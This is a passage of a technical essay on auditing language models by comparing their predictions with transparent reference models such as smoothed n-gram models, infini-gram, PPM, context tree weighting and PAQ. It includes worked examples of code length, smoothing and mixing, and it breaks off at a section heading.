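# Using classical compressors as reference models to audit what language models learn

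## Prediction, code length and the idea of a reference model

Classical text compressors and modern language models both read a text from left to right and estimate at each point what will come next. The compressor, like the closely related n-gram model, bases its estimates on counts of what came before, which a person can look up. A language model computes its estimates from millions or billions of numerical weights set during training, and nobody can simply read off from those weights why one word was more likely than another.

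That difference suggests a way to audit the larger system, using the transparent program as a reference model. The auditor runs both programs on the same text, compares their predictions piece by piece, sets aside the ones that the counts already explain, and examines the rest.

### Predicting the next token

*N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a machine learning model that assigns a probability to each possible next word. In practice the unit is usually the token, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens beforehand, and different models use different tokenizers. Computers store the text in each token as bytes, which are eight binary digits each. Plain English takes one byte for each letter, space or comma.

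Jurafsky and Martin use the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". A language model spreads its probability for the next token over its whole vocabulary, giving more to *blue* or *clear* than to *refrigerator*, and the probabilities sum to one. The model's score depends only on the probability it gave to the actual next token. This score, called the loss or surprisal, is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability, measured in bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, 1/4 gives two, 1/8 gives three, and 1/1000 gives about ten. A probability of 0.99 gives just over 0.01 bits. If the actual next token had a probability of zero, the loss is infinite, so a usable model must give every token a probability above zero.

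The loss on a passage is the sum of the losses on its tokens. This is because the probability of the passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. Developers train large language models by adjusting the weights to reduce this sum over enormous collections of text. Whatever a model learns about grammar, facts or arithmetic at this stage, it learns because doing so lowers the loss.

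### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

The loss on a token is also the number of bits that someone with the model needs to store it. Bell, Cleary and Witten (1990), in *Text Compression*, call data compression "inextricably bound up with prediction". They give the extreme case of someone who could predict a message infallibly and so would not need to receive it at all.

Arithmetic coding makes the connection between prediction and code length exact by turning a whole message into a single number between 0 and 1. Suppose there are only four possible tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The coder divides the interval among them in order, giving each a stretch as wide as its probability, so the third token gets the stretch from 0.75 up to 0.875. In binary, every number in that stretch begins with 0.110, and no number outside it does. The three digits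 110 are therefore enough to identify the token, so a token with probability 1/8 takes three bits to encode.

The coder divides that narrow stretch in the same way for the next token, using the model's new probabilities, and continues until the end of the text. The less likely a token is, the more it shrinks the stretch and the more digits it adds. The decoder runs an identical copy of the model, recovers each token by finding which stretch contains the number, and feeds that token to the model before decoding the next one.

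Probabilities need not be powers of a half, because no digit has to belong to one particular token. *Arithmetic Coding for Data Compression* (Witten, Neal and Cleary, 1987) works through the five-symbol message "eaii!", whose symbols have probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The interval narrows to the numbers between 0.23354 and 0.2336. Its width, 0.00006, is the product of the five probabilities and corresponds to an ideal length of about 14 bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) reports that, with exact arithmetic, rounding at the end adds about one bit to the ideal length of the entire sequence.

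An auditor can therefore find the compressed size by summing the losses, without compressing anything, as Bell and colleagues point out. Code lengths can also be converted into probabilities, so a compressor that doesn't output probabilities can still be used for prediction. One compresses the text so far, then compresses it again with each candidate continuation attached, and notes how many bits each candidate adds. A candidate that adds three bits has an implied probability of 1/8, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

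Loss per token is a poor basis for comparing models that use different tokenizers. For example, one model might split a 1,000-byte passage into 200 tokens with an average loss of 4 bits per token, while another splits it into 250 tokens with an average loss of 3.2 bits. The second model has a lower loss per token, but both need 800 bits to encode the passage. Dividing by the number of bytes instead gives both the same score, 0.8 bits per byte. An uncompressed file takes 8 bits per byte, so either model would compress the passage to a tenth of its size.

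### Counts that a person can look up

The simplest reference model is the n-gram model, which estimates the next token from counts of what followed the last n−1 tokens in some corpus. A bigram model uses the previous token, and a trigram model uses the previous two. N-gram models use short contexts because most long ones never occur twice, and even the whole web is too small to give reliable counts for entire sentences.

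Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the arithmetic with 9,332 sentences that people addressed to an old restaurant-advice system in Berkeley, California. The word *i* occurs 2,533 times in them and *want* follows it 827 times, so a bigram model gives *want* a probability of 0.33 after *i*. The full sentence "i want english food" has a probability of 0.000031, or 15 bits. The word *english* accounts for nearly ten of those bits because it follows *want* only about once in 927 occurrences, a probability of 0.0011.

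A reference model is transparent if a person can trace every prediction to counts and look them up. A transparent model can still be large. Google built a table of five-word sequences from a trillion words of web text, and although nobody could read it all, anyone with a copy can check an entry. The term fits some compressors less well than others. Many build their counts from the text as they compress it, and the strongest blend the predictions of hundreds of context models, so the term applies to them only loosely.

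A neural language model passes the tokens of the context, often thousands of them, through many layers of arithmetic, and it uses largely the same weights for every prediction. We can observe that it gave *english* a probability of 0.02, but it has no table entry that produced that number.

### From Shannon's English to language models

Measuring English against tables of counts is as old as information theory. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) constructed a series of artificial languages that approach English step by step. The simplest draws letters and spaces at random. The next matches the frequency of each letter, the one after that matches the frequency of each pair, and so on. For the pairs, he opened a book at random and picked a letter, turned to another page, read until he met that letter again, and wrote down whatever followed it. The same procedure with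 pairs of words produced "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". He stopped there because going further would have taken enormous labour.

Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) gave entropies for the series, which the table below lists beside his earlier samples. Each entropy is the average loss of a predictor that has exactly the right probabilities for the given amount of context.

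| What the model counts | Start of Shannon's sample | Bits per letter (26 letters and a space) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, all symbols equally likely | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ | 4.76 |
| Single letters | OCRO HLI RGWR NMIELWIS | 4.03 |
| Pairs of letters | ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE | 3.32 |
| Triples of letters | IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT | 3.1 |
| Single words | REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN | 2.14 |

Tables of this kind omit most of what a reader knows about the language, so Shannon used human subjects. He had a subject guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and gave the correct letter after each mistake. The subject got 89 of 129 letters right, and the errors clustered at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways. In a second version, the subject kept guessing until correct and needed only one guess for 79 of 102 symbols.

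Shannon then observed that an identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could rebuild the text from the list of guess numbers alone. The decoder's copy of the model has the same role in arithmetic coding.

Shannon used such guesses, made with 100 letters of context, to bound the entropy of English between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. His evidence was thin, since it came from a single subject. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) point this out in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, and they repeated the experiment online on a much larger scale. In 1978, Cover and King had asked twelve people to bet on the next letter instead of guessing it, which also reveals how confident they were. Bell and colleagues report the result as 1.25 to 1.35 bits and consider it the most reliable estimate of its time.

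Counts of letter triples reduce the figure from 4.76 bits to 3.1, while a human reader reaches roughly one bit. This is already the modern comparison in outline, with counts accounting for part of the reduction and something else accounting for the rest. But the size of the remainder depends on which counts are used. Shannon estimated about 2.3 bits per letter, excluding spaces, when the statistics extend over eight letters, so a bigger table would close a good part of the gap by itself.

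Compressors turned these approximations into working software. According to Witten and colleagues, two quite different kinds of model could encode ordinary mixed-case English in around 2.2 bits per character by 1987. The predictor and the coder are separate parts, so one can replace the predictor without changing the coder. Mahoney's *Neural Network Compression FAQ* described doing this in 2000, with a neural network replacing the n-gram statistics.

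Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* records progress since then, ranking programs by how small they can make the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. As of March 2026, the everyday program gzip compressed the file to 2.58 bits per byte, a compressor of the n-gram type to 1.47, and the strongest blend of context models to 0.86. The leader, at 0.85, was a neural network of the type used in today's language models, trained from scratch on the file as it compressed it.

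Delétang and colleagues used models that were already trained. They fed the same Wikipedia file, in 2,048-byte pieces, to Google DeepMind's Chinchilla language models and used the models' probabilities for arithmetic coding. The largest model, with 70 billion weights, compressed the file to 8.3% of its size, or 0.664 bits per byte. Gzip compressed it to 32.3% when given the whole file at once, but only to 48.1% when given 2,048-byte pieces.

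The 8.3% excludes the model's weights. Including them, at two bytes each, would make the compressed file 140 times as large as the original. The scheme therefore doesn't save disk space, but this matters less if the aim is only to compare predictions. A bigger problem for an auditor is that Chinchilla was trained on large text collections that may well have included much of Wikipedia, so some of the gain could come from memorization.

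Language-model compression has since become an engineering field. *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (Adams, Neubauer and colleagues, 2026) reports compressing text to about a seventh of its size at 181 kilobytes per second on one graphics processor. Most measurements have been on English, but *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms* (Haddadi and Teahan, 2026) tests other languages and unstructured text.

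*Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) comes close to the audit idea, though it was not designed for auditing. It pairs a small language model of 135 million weights with an n-gram model that builds its counts from the document as it goes. When the n-gram prediction is confident enough, the program skips the neural network. On highly compressible text, it does this between 30% and 70% of the time, and compression improves. The system reaches 0.94 bits per byte on the first 100 million bytes of the Wikipedia file, again without counting the weights.

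### Two claims

Compressors and language models can therefore be measured in the same unit, but this alone does not show what an auditor can learn from the difference between them. The proposal includes two claims about that, which need to be examined separately.

A classical model can account for a measurable part of what a language model predicts. Suppose the reference model gives the next token a probability of 1/8 and the language model gives it 1/2. The losses are three bits and one bit, and the difference of two bits is the residual gain on that token. If both losses are one bit, the residual gain is zero and the counts predict the token as well as the network does. If the reference model does better, the residual gain is negative. To "account for" a prediction here means to match it from counts, though the network may have arrived at the same probability in a completely different way.

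The other claim is that the residual gain points to the capabilities an auditor cares about. A capability is a model's ability to do a defined task, such as finding a flaw in a program, and is measured by success on that task, not by average loss. For this claim to hold, tokens with a large residual gain would have to be common where the model uses such capabilities and rarer elsewhere.

Either claim could be true without the other. Counts might explain most of a model's predictions and leave only rare names and formatting habits, which don't matter for safety. Or a weak reference model might explain very little, leaving a remainder that contains the dangerous skills but is too large to search. Code length cannot distinguish these cases, because it does not measure what a text means or what someone could do with it. Shannon wrote in 1948 that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant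 to the engineering problem", but an audit for capabilities has to consider them.

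## Choosing and building the reference model

A stronger reference model leaves a smaller residual gain, but it may be so complicated that its predictions also need explaining. The auditor therefore has to check how each candidate makes predictions, whether its probabilities sum to one, and how far a person can trace a prediction back to the text it is based on.

### Smoothed n-gram models

A raw table of counts fails when the test text contains a sequence that the corpus lacks. Jurafsky and Martin describe a corpus that has the words *ruby* and *slippers* but not the phrase *ruby slippers*. A bigram model built from it gives *slippers* a probability of zero after *ruby*, so the loss on any passage containing the phrase is infinite. Smoothing avoids this by moving some probability from sequences that occurred in the corpus to sequences that did not.

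The crudest way is to add one to every count, which takes far too much probability from the word pairs that were seen. In the Berkeley restaurant data, *to* follows *want* 608 times, giving it a probability of 0.66. Adding one for each of the 1,446 words in the vocabulary lowers that to 0.26, and the loss rises from 0.6 bits to 1.9. An auditor who used this method would credit the language model with more than one bit of residual gain on a word pair that plain counts predict well.

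Kneser-Ney smoothing subtracts instead of adding. It starts, as Singh (2024), in *N-Grams and Language Models*, notes, from an empirical observation. If one counts word pairs in one corpus and looks for the same pairs in a second corpus of similar size, they turn up slightly less often, and the shortfall is nearly constant at around three quarters of an occurrence. The method therefore subtracts a fixed discount D from every count and passes the freed probability to a shorter context:

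P(w | h) = max(c(hw) − D, 0) / c(h) + [D × T(h) / c(h)] × P(w | h′)

Here h is the context and c(h) is how often it occurred. T(h) is the number of different tokens that followed it, and h′ is the same context without its earliest token. Suppose a context occurred ten times, four different tokens followed it, and D is 0.75. The discount removes three of the ten counts, so 30% of the probability goes to the shorter context. The second term adds back exactly the probability removed from the first, so the probabilities still sum to one.

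When Kneser-Ney falls back to a shorter context, it counts how many different tokens a token has followed rather than how often it occurred. *Francisco*, for example, may be frequent in a corpus, but it nearly always follows *San*, so it is a poor guess after an unfamiliar word.

According to Jurafsky and Martin, a variant with several discounts became the standard baseline for n-gram modelling around 2000. Free toolkits such as KenLM and SRILM build such models. It is a sensible first choice for an audit because every token gets a finite loss and a person can reproduce any prediction of a five-gram model with a few lookups and some arithmetic. Its main weakness is that it only matches identical tokens, so having seen *red shoes* a thousand times doesn't help it predict *crimson shoes*.

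Some very large n-gram models use stupid backoff, a shortcut that Google researchers introduced in 2007. If the full sequence occurs in the corpus, its score is the plain relative frequency. Otherwise the score is 0.4 times the score in the next shorter context. The scores can add up to more than one. For example, if one token followed a context three times and another followed it once, their scores of 0.75 and 0.25 already add up to one, but every other token in the vocabulary also gets a score. Stupid backoff was good enough for choosing between candidate translations, but it is unsuitable for measuring loss unless the auditor first divides each score by the total over the whole vocabulary.

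### The longest match in the corpus

A five-gram model ignores everything more than four tokens back. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, removed the limit. Their ∞-gram model takes the text so far, finds the longest stretch at the end of it that occurs anywhere in the corpus, and counts what came next in those places. For a text with tokens w₁, w₂ and so on, the prediction for token wᵢ is

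P∞(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) = count(wᵢ₋ₙ₊₁ … wᵢ) / count(wᵢ₋ₙ₊₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

where n is the largest value for which the denominator is above zero. This value, the effective n, is one more than the length of the matched stretch.

Ordinary backoff shortens the context until it finds one that the candidate next token has followed. Different candidates can therefore use contexts of different lengths, and their probabilities don't sum to 1 without a correction. The ∞-gram model fixes the context before considering any candidate, so all candidates share one denominator and their probabilities sum to 1.

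The model still assigns zero probability to some tokens. In the trillion-token corpus that Liu and colleagues indexed, the words "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" appear 42 times, always followed by *Approach*, because they begin the title of a well-known textbook. The model therefore gives *Approach* a probability of one and every other token zero. If a test text continues with *Introduction* instead, the loss is infinite. More than half of the tokens in their test documents had an all-or-nothing estimate of this kind, and a single miss makes the average loss infinite.

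For this reason Liu and colleagues report no perplexity for the ∞-gram model alone. (Perplexity is two raised to the power of the average loss per token.) They report how often it gives the actual next token a probability above one half, which is 47% of the time, and they report the perplexity of a mixture with a neural language model:

P = λ P∞ + (1 − λ) P(neural)

Liu and colleagues mixed their estimates with those of a neural model, which suited their aim of improving neural models. In an audit, this would put a neural network inside the reference, which defeats the purpose. Using a Kneser-Ney model instead would also give every token some probability, and the result would stay readable. An auditor could choose the mixing weight λ as Liu and colleagues did, on separate validation text. They used one value when the estimate gave a single token all the probability and another value otherwise,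 because the all-or-nothing estimates were more reliable.

The ∞-gram model is the easiest of the candidates to trace because of how it stores the corpus. Its engine, infini-gram, keeps the corpus itself and a suffix array rather than a table of counts. The suffix array lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For the toy string "aabaca", the sorted list is *a*, *aabaca*, *abaca*, *aca*, *baca*, *ca*. Entries that begin with the same phrase are next to each other, so the engine can count them by finding the first and the last. Here the first four entries begin with *a*, so *a* occurs four times. Each entry also points to a place where the phrase occurs, so the auditor can read the documents (sometimes only one) behind a prediction.

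### Prediction by partial matching

Prediction by partial matching, or PPM, is a compression method that Cleary and Witten published in 1984. It usually works on bytes, starts with no counts, and builds them from the file as it goes. Like the ∞-gram model, it begins with the longest context it can use, typically up to five to eight bytes. But it always reserves some probability for a symbol it hasn't yet seen in that context. PPM divides this reserve, called the escape, among the remaining symbols according to the next shorter context.

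A common rule sets the escape's count to the number of different symbols seen in the context so far, because each of them was new once. *Micro-Diffusion Compression* (Tacconelli, 2026) gives this rule as a formula.

For example, after a model with contexts of up to two letters reads "abracadabra", its current context is "ra", which occurred once before and was followed by *c*. So *c* and the escape each have a count of one and a probability of 1/2. After an escape, the model uses the context "a", which has been followed by *b* twice, *c* once and *d* once. It can exclude *c*, because an escape from "ra" already means that the next letter is not *c*. The remaining counts are two for *b*, one for *d* and two for the escape, for a total of five. The probability of *d* is therefore 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10, a loss of 3.3 bits.

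The table gives the rest of the prediction, for an alphabet of 26 letters.

| Next letter | Source of the prediction | Probability | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | context "ra" | 1/2 | 1.0 |
| b | escape, then context "a" | 1/2 × 2/5 = 1/5 | 2.3 |
| d | escape, then context "a" | 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10 | 3.3 |
| a | two escapes, then overall letter counts | 1/2 × 2/5 × 5/9 = 1/9 | 3.2 |
| r | two escapes, then overall letter counts | 1/2 × 2/5 × 2/9 = 2/45 | 4.5 |
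| each of the other 21 | three escapes, then equal shares | 2/945 | 8.9 |

The probabilities sum to one only because *c* was left out, a step called exclusion. Knoll and de Freitas (2011), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Predictive Coding with PAQ*, print a table for the same string without exclusion, where *d* gets 1/7 in the context "a" and so 1/14 overall, or 3.8 bits. The missing probability is assigned to *c* in the context "a", where it can never be used. A file compressed this way still decodes correctly, but every loss after an escape is slightly too high. An auditor should use exclusion or rescale the probabilities.

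There is no single right way to decide how much probability to reserve for the escape. Mahoney's *Data Compression Explained* (2013) illustrates the problem with ten marbles drawn from an urn. Eight are blue, one is green and one is white, and the problem is to estimate how likely the next marble is to be a new colour. The answer may also depend on the order in which the marbles were drawn. Modern versions of PPM learn the escape probability from how often escapes happened in similar situations earlier in the file. This improves compression, but anyone checking a prediction must also follow a second set of counts.

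Heavy smoothing also distorts the result. Tacconelli describes models that start each context with half a count for each of the 256 possible bytes, or 128 imaginary observations in total. After the context has occurred five times, these still carry 96% of the weight. In his example, the smoothed model estimates a probability of 0.515 for a yes-or-no outcome whose true probability is 0.9, so encoding that outcome takes 0.96 bits instead of 0.15. The auditor would count the difference as residual gain, even though the language model had learned no pattern that was missing from the counts.

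### Context tree weighting

PPM predicts from the longest context it has seen before and falls back to shorter ones only after an escape. Context tree weighting (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) averages the predictions from all context lengths, giving more weight to those that have predicted well.

The program predicts one bit at a time. For each context, it keeps two counts, n₀ and n₁, of the zeros and ones that followed that context, and estimates the probability of a one as (n₁ + ½) / (n₀ + n₁ + 1). After three ones and one zero, for example, the estimate is 3.5/5, or 0.7. When only one kind of bit has followed a context, the program uses a different formula that predicts that bit more strongly. After three ones and no zeros, it gives a one a probability of about 0.956. Neither formula gives any bit a probability of zero.

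The program then works from the longest context down to the shortest. At each length i it combines the context's own estimate eᵢ with the result pᵢ₊₁ from the longer contexts:

pᵢ = (wᵢ eᵢ + pᵢ₊₁) / (wᵢ + 1)

Once the actual bit is known, the algorithm multiplies the weight wᵢ by the probability eᵢ gave that bit and divides by the probability pᵢ₊₁ gave it. Suppose the shorter context gives a 1 bit probability 0.75, the longer contexts give it 0.25, and the weight is 1. The combined prediction is 0.5. If a 1 bit follows, the weight becomes 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, and the same two estimates would then combine to 0.625.

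Each weight measures how much more probability the shorter context has assigned to the observed data than the longer ones have, and it needs no tuning. The predictions are normalised, and a fixed rule computes every number in them from counts. *Context Tree Weighting (CTW)*, on data-compression.info, describes the method as optimal in the sense that it reaches a theoretical lower bound on code length.

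Context tree weighting is less impressive on real files, because its bound assumes statistics that stay the same throughout, and in most documents they drift. Mahoney's tests use the Calgary corpus, a standard collection of 14 files with about 3.1 million bytes of books, papers, program code and some non-text data. The published program for context tree weighting compressed it to 767,594 bytes in 62 seconds, while a good PPM program compressed it to 740,737 bytes in two seconds. An auditor might still choose context tree weighting because its predictions are easy to justify.

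### Context mixing

PPM and context tree weighting predict each symbol using only unbroken runs of text that end just before it. *Adaptive Weighing of Context Models for Lossless Data Compression* (Mahoney, 2005) describes PAQ, a family of programs without this restriction. A context in PAQ can be anything computable from the earlier text, such as the current word ignoring capitalization, or the column number in a table.

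Sparse contexts are the most interesting of these for language. The word *and* tends to come two words after *between*, whatever the word in the gap is. An n-gram model has to learn this separately for *between Monday*, *between London* and every other pair, while a model with a sparse context that keeps *between* and skips the next word can learn it once. The 2003 versions of PAQ started with three sparse models, each using two bytes with a gap of one to three bytes between them. PAQ6 had nine, and its 2004 offshoot PAQAR had 17.

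Mahoney reports that the first three helped with some binary files, which is weak evidence about how they would do on text. PAQ6 also had word models that skip a word, which are closer to what an auditor of language models would want.

PAQ also differs from PPM in giving recent evidence more weight. *The PAQ1 Data Compression Program* (Mahoney, 2002) uses the example of a file that contains *can* three times, then *cat*, and then *ca* again. PPM gives *t* a probability of 1/4, because it followed *ca* once in four times. But recent text is a better guide than old text, and weighting each occurrence by how recent it is gives 0.48. PAQ gets a similar effect by discarding part of the evidence for the opposite bit whenever it sees a zero or a one. After ten zeros and then five ones, plain counting gives a probability of 1/3 that the next bit is a one, while PAQ's rule gives 5/7. The drawback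 is that checking such a count requires replaying the updates in order, rather than just searching for the context and adding up what follows.

PAQ makes predictions from many contexts and has to combine them, but probability theory does not determine how. If a 1 bit is likely in context A and likely in context B, but the two contexts have never occurred together, its probability when both are present could be anything. Since 2005, PAQ has combined its predictions using logistic mixing.

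Each model i gives a probability pᵢ that the next bit is a one. The mixer first converts it to a scale on which certainty counts for more:

stretch(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.5 becomes zero, so a model with no information has no effect. A probability of 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.99 becomes 4.6, while 0.1 becomes −2.2. The mixer multiplies each stretched value by a weight wᵢ, adds them up, and converts the sum back to a probability:

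p = squash(Σ wᵢ stretch(pᵢ)), where squash(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

When the actual bit y is known, as zero or one, the mixer adjusts each weight:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + λ (y − p) stretch(pᵢ)

The learning rate λ is typically about 0.01. The rule moves each weight in the direction that would have lowered the loss on the bit just read.

Suppose an ordinary context gives a probability of 0.9 that the next bit is 1 and has weight 0.6, while a sparse context gives a probability of 0.6 and has weight 0.4. The stretched values are 2.20 and 0.41, and their weighted sum is 1.48, which gives a mixed probability of 0.81, compared with 0.78 for a plain weighted average. If the bit is 1, the loss is 0.3 bits and the first weight rises by 0.004. If it is 0, the loss is 2.4 bits and the first weight falls by 0.018, because the ordinary context gave that outcome a probability of only 0.1. The second weight moves in the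 same direction each time, but by less than a fifth as much.

PAQ's developers found their mixing formula by experiment. Mattern (2013) later justified it in *Mixing Strategies in Data Compression*, showing that it gives the single prediction with the smallest weighted divergence from all the separate predictions. *Linear and Geometric Mixtures* (2013) added the first theoretical guarantees for PAQ's mixing and noted that no justification had existed before 2012.

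Normalisation is simple because the program predicts one bit at a time, assigning probabilities p and 1 − p to its two possible values. The probability of a byte is the product of eight such bit probabilities, and these products sum to one over all 256 bytes.

### What a stronger reference costs

A unit in a neural network also stretches, weights, sums and squashes. *The PAQ Data Compression Programs*, the project's page, describes the mixer as a neural network from the seventh version on. Knoll and de Freitas worked out the structure of one later version, paq8l, largely by reading its source code. Paq8l has 552 predictors, which feed a first layer with 1,700,160 weights. The program uses 3,864 of these weights for any one bit, depending on the bytes it has just read. A second layer combines seven results from the first, and a table then corrects the outcome based on past errors. Knoll and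 de Freitas could explain some of these parts in statistical terms, but an intuitive explanation of others remained "elusive".

Paq8l is still partly transparent. Within a single mixing step, multiplying each context's weight by its stretched probability shows how far that context pushed the prediction up or down, and a person could read the full list. But predicting one byte involves about 31,000 first-layer weights over its eight bits, and each weight depends on everything the program has already read. Paq8l is therefore similarly hard to read to a language model, even though it is much smaller.

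The figures below, from *Data Compression Explained*, show the benefit on the Calgary corpus. Times were measured on, or adjusted to, a 2.0 GHz processor, and sizes are converted here to bits per byte.

| Program | Method | Bits per byte | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTW | context tree weighting | 1.95 | 62 |
| ppmd | PPM | 1.89 | 2 |
| PAQ1 (2002) | mixing with fixed weights | 1.83 | 13 |
| PAQ4 (2003) | mixing with learned weights | 1.71 | 43 |
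| ppmonstr | PPM with elaborate escape estimates | 1.70 | 8 |
| PAQ8L (2007) | logistic mixing, hundreds of models | 1.52 | 368 |

The comparison slightly favors PAQ because the PAQ programs compressed the files together and could use similarities between them, while the other programs compressed each file separately.

It also includes images and executable programs, where PAQ's special contexts help most. In Knoll and de Freitas's results for each file, paq8l needed 0.35 bits per byte on a scanned picture, half the 0.70 needed by one of the best PPM programs. It saved only 6% on a novel, *Far from the Madding Crowd* (2.01 against 2.14), and 11% on a C program. An auditor working with a single English book would therefore gain little from PAQ's extra complexity.

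The gap may be wider on larger collections. Tacconelli reports that a recent PAQ version compresses the first 100 million bytes of Wikipedia to about 1.27 bits per byte. His own program, which adds several models and a correction stage to PPM with contexts of up to four bytes, reaches 1.75.

Mahoney's ZPAQ, a standardised successor to PAQ, also offers a compromise, because it lets the user define the reference model as a short list of components. One configuration he gives has eight: a chain of contexts from zero to five bytes, a search for longer matches, and a single mixer. An auditor could build a model of this size, add a few sparse contexts, and still be able to break down its predictions by component.

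### Copying from the same document

Language models are good at repeating things from earlier in a document. If a report has introduced a Dr Okonkwo-Reyes, the model will easily complete the name the second time. A table of counts from some other corpus cannot do this in-context copying, so an auditor who doesn't want to count it as residual gain needs a reference model that can copy too.

Compressors have long had a component for predicting repeated text. PAQ's match model looks for the last place the most recent bytes occurred and predicts what came next there. ZPAQ sets the probability with a transparent rule that never reaches certainty. After a match of L bytes, the next bit has a probability of 1 − 1/(8L) of being the same as before, which is 63/64 for an eight-byte match.

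Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-head Ngram Models*, added copying to the ∞-gram model. They named the result Induction-Gram after induction heads, parts of neural language models that do similar copying. Induction-Gram searches the reference corpus and up to 1,024 tokens of preceding text for the longest match in each. If the longer match passes a threshold of eight or nine tokens, depending on the tokenizer, the model predicts from that source. If the matches are equally long, it uses the preceding text.

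When neither match is long enough, Induction-Gram uses fuzzy matching. It compares the last few tokens with every earlier passage in the document and scores each one for similarity. Two passages are similar if they would lead to similar next-token predictions, even if their wording differs. The token that followed each passage then receives that passage's score as a fractional count.

Copying helped most when the corpus differed most from the test text. With a corpus of 10 billion tokens of web text, the ∞-gram model's top guess was right for 27.1% of tokens in the Pile, a large mixed collection, and Induction-Gram raised this to 42.1%. With 383 billion tokens from the Pile, accuracy on the Pile test rose only from 49.2% to 50.3%, and accuracy on a different web collection fell from 39.3% to 38.0%. Llama 2, a neural model with seven billion weights, scored 64.4% on the Pile test.

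Kim and colleagues describe the method as fully interpretable, and a person can see which earlier passage each prediction came from. But the similarity scores come from a small neural network of three or four layers, trained to imitate a large language model, and nobody can look up why two passages scored as similar. In an audit, this network would also bring some of what a language model has learned into the reference, so it would no longer show up as residual gain. Exact matching avoids both problems. It is weaker, but even with no corpus it predicted 32.6% of the Pile tokens correctly.

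Induction-Gram also inherits the ∞-gram model's zero probabilities, which is why Kim and colleagues report accuracy but not perplexity. An auditor would have to mix it with a smoothed model before measuring loss.

### Choices to record

Two auditors could run the same kind of reference model on the same text and get different residual gains if they built it differently. So an audit report has to include enough detail for someone else to rebuild the reference model.

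The corpus probably matters most. The best choice is the language model's own training data, since both models are then built from the same text and the residual gain reflects what the network did with it. With any other corpus, some of the gain may come from text that was missing from the reference's data. Liu and colleagues saw the effect of the reverse mismatch, where the reference included text that the language model had not trained on. Adding ∞-gram predictions from the Pile closed 34% of the gap to perfect perplexity for a GPT-2 model, which had trained on other data, but only 16% for a similar-sized model that had trained on the Pile.

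When developers keep their training data secret, as they often do, the auditor needs a substitute, which should resemble the test text. Jurafsky and Martin trained n-gram models on Shakespeare and on the *Wall Street Journal*, and sentences generated from the two had almost no phrases in common. A larger corpus does not make up for a poor match. On the test set of BabyLM, a small collection for language-learning research, Kim and colleagues got 39.0% accuracy from an ∞-gram model with 19 million tokens of matching text, and 33.5% from one with 383 billion tokens of the Pile. When the match is good, more text keeps helping. Liu and colleagues repeatedly halved their corpus and found that each halving reduced the improvement by about the same amount.

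The auditor should also record the tokenizer, because counts made with one tokenizer can't be used with another, and list any documents removed because they overlap with the test. With Infini-gram, the auditor can easily remove documents by indexing them separately and subtracting their counts.

The order, meaning the longest context the model may use, affects which patterns it can account for. On *Wall Street Journal* text, Jurafsky and Martin's figures correspond to a loss of 9.9 bits per word with no context, 7.4 with one word and 6.8 with two, so the first word of context helps most. Short contexts capture grammar and common phrasing, but longer ones increasingly lead the model to quote its training text. Jurafsky and Martin's four-gram model of Shakespeare produced "It cannot be but so", a direct quotation from *King John*, because only six different tokens follow "It cannot be" in all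 the plays and poems. In the test documents of Liu and colleagues, the median effective n was 7. An auditor looking for memorised text would want the long matches, while one measuring what local statistics explain should stop at about five tokens. Reporting several orders side by side takes little extra work.

The reference model's counts can either stay fixed during the test or update with the test text. If they stay fixed, its statistics come only from its corpus, and a document's score doesn't depend on its position in the test. But a language model can pick up names and habits from its context even though its weights don't change, and all of that will appear as residual gain.

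Updating the counts makes the comparison fairer in this respect. Knoll and de Freitas trained PAQ8 on a Jules Verne novel and typed "My name is Byron Knoll. My name is B", and the program completed the name. If the auditor runs the reference with and without updating, the difference in loss directly measures how much the document itself helped. An auditor who updates the counts should also note whether they are reset for each document, because if they carry over, the order of the documents affects the result.

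Size limits are easy to forget because programs often apply them silently. Large n-gram tables usually leave out rare sequences. When a PPM program runs out of memory, it may discard all its counts and start again, while the standard program for context tree weighting stops adding new contexts. Such limits can raise the loss considerably. On the Calgary files, paq8l averaged 1.93 bits per byte at the second-lowest of its nine memory settings and 1.73 at a middle setting with a limit of 233 megabytes. Seven times as much memory made almost no further difference. A simple precaution is to raise the limit until the loss stops falling.

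For the largest corpora, storage limits the choice of reference model. Liu and colleagues estimate that a plain table of five-grams from 1.4 trillion tokens would take 28 terabytes. Their suffix array takes about 10 terabytes for the same corpus, at seven bytes per token (two for the token and five for the pointer), and allows contexts of any length. Building it took two days on one machine with 128 processor cores. The index stays on disk, and no GPU is needed.

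Speed depends on what the auditor needs to compute. On that corpus, the engine counts a phrase of any length in about 20 milliseconds. Computing the ∞-gram probability of a single token takes 135 milliseconds, but only 20 when the tokens are consecutive, because each search can reuse results from the previous one. At that rate, a test text of a million tokens takes about five and a half hours on an eight-core machine. Computing the probabilities of all possible next tokens takes 180 milliseconds per position, or 50 hours for the same text. Most audits can avoid this slower calculation, because measuring the loss of the ∞-gram part requires only the probability of the token that occurred.

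## Computing what the reference accounts for and what is left over

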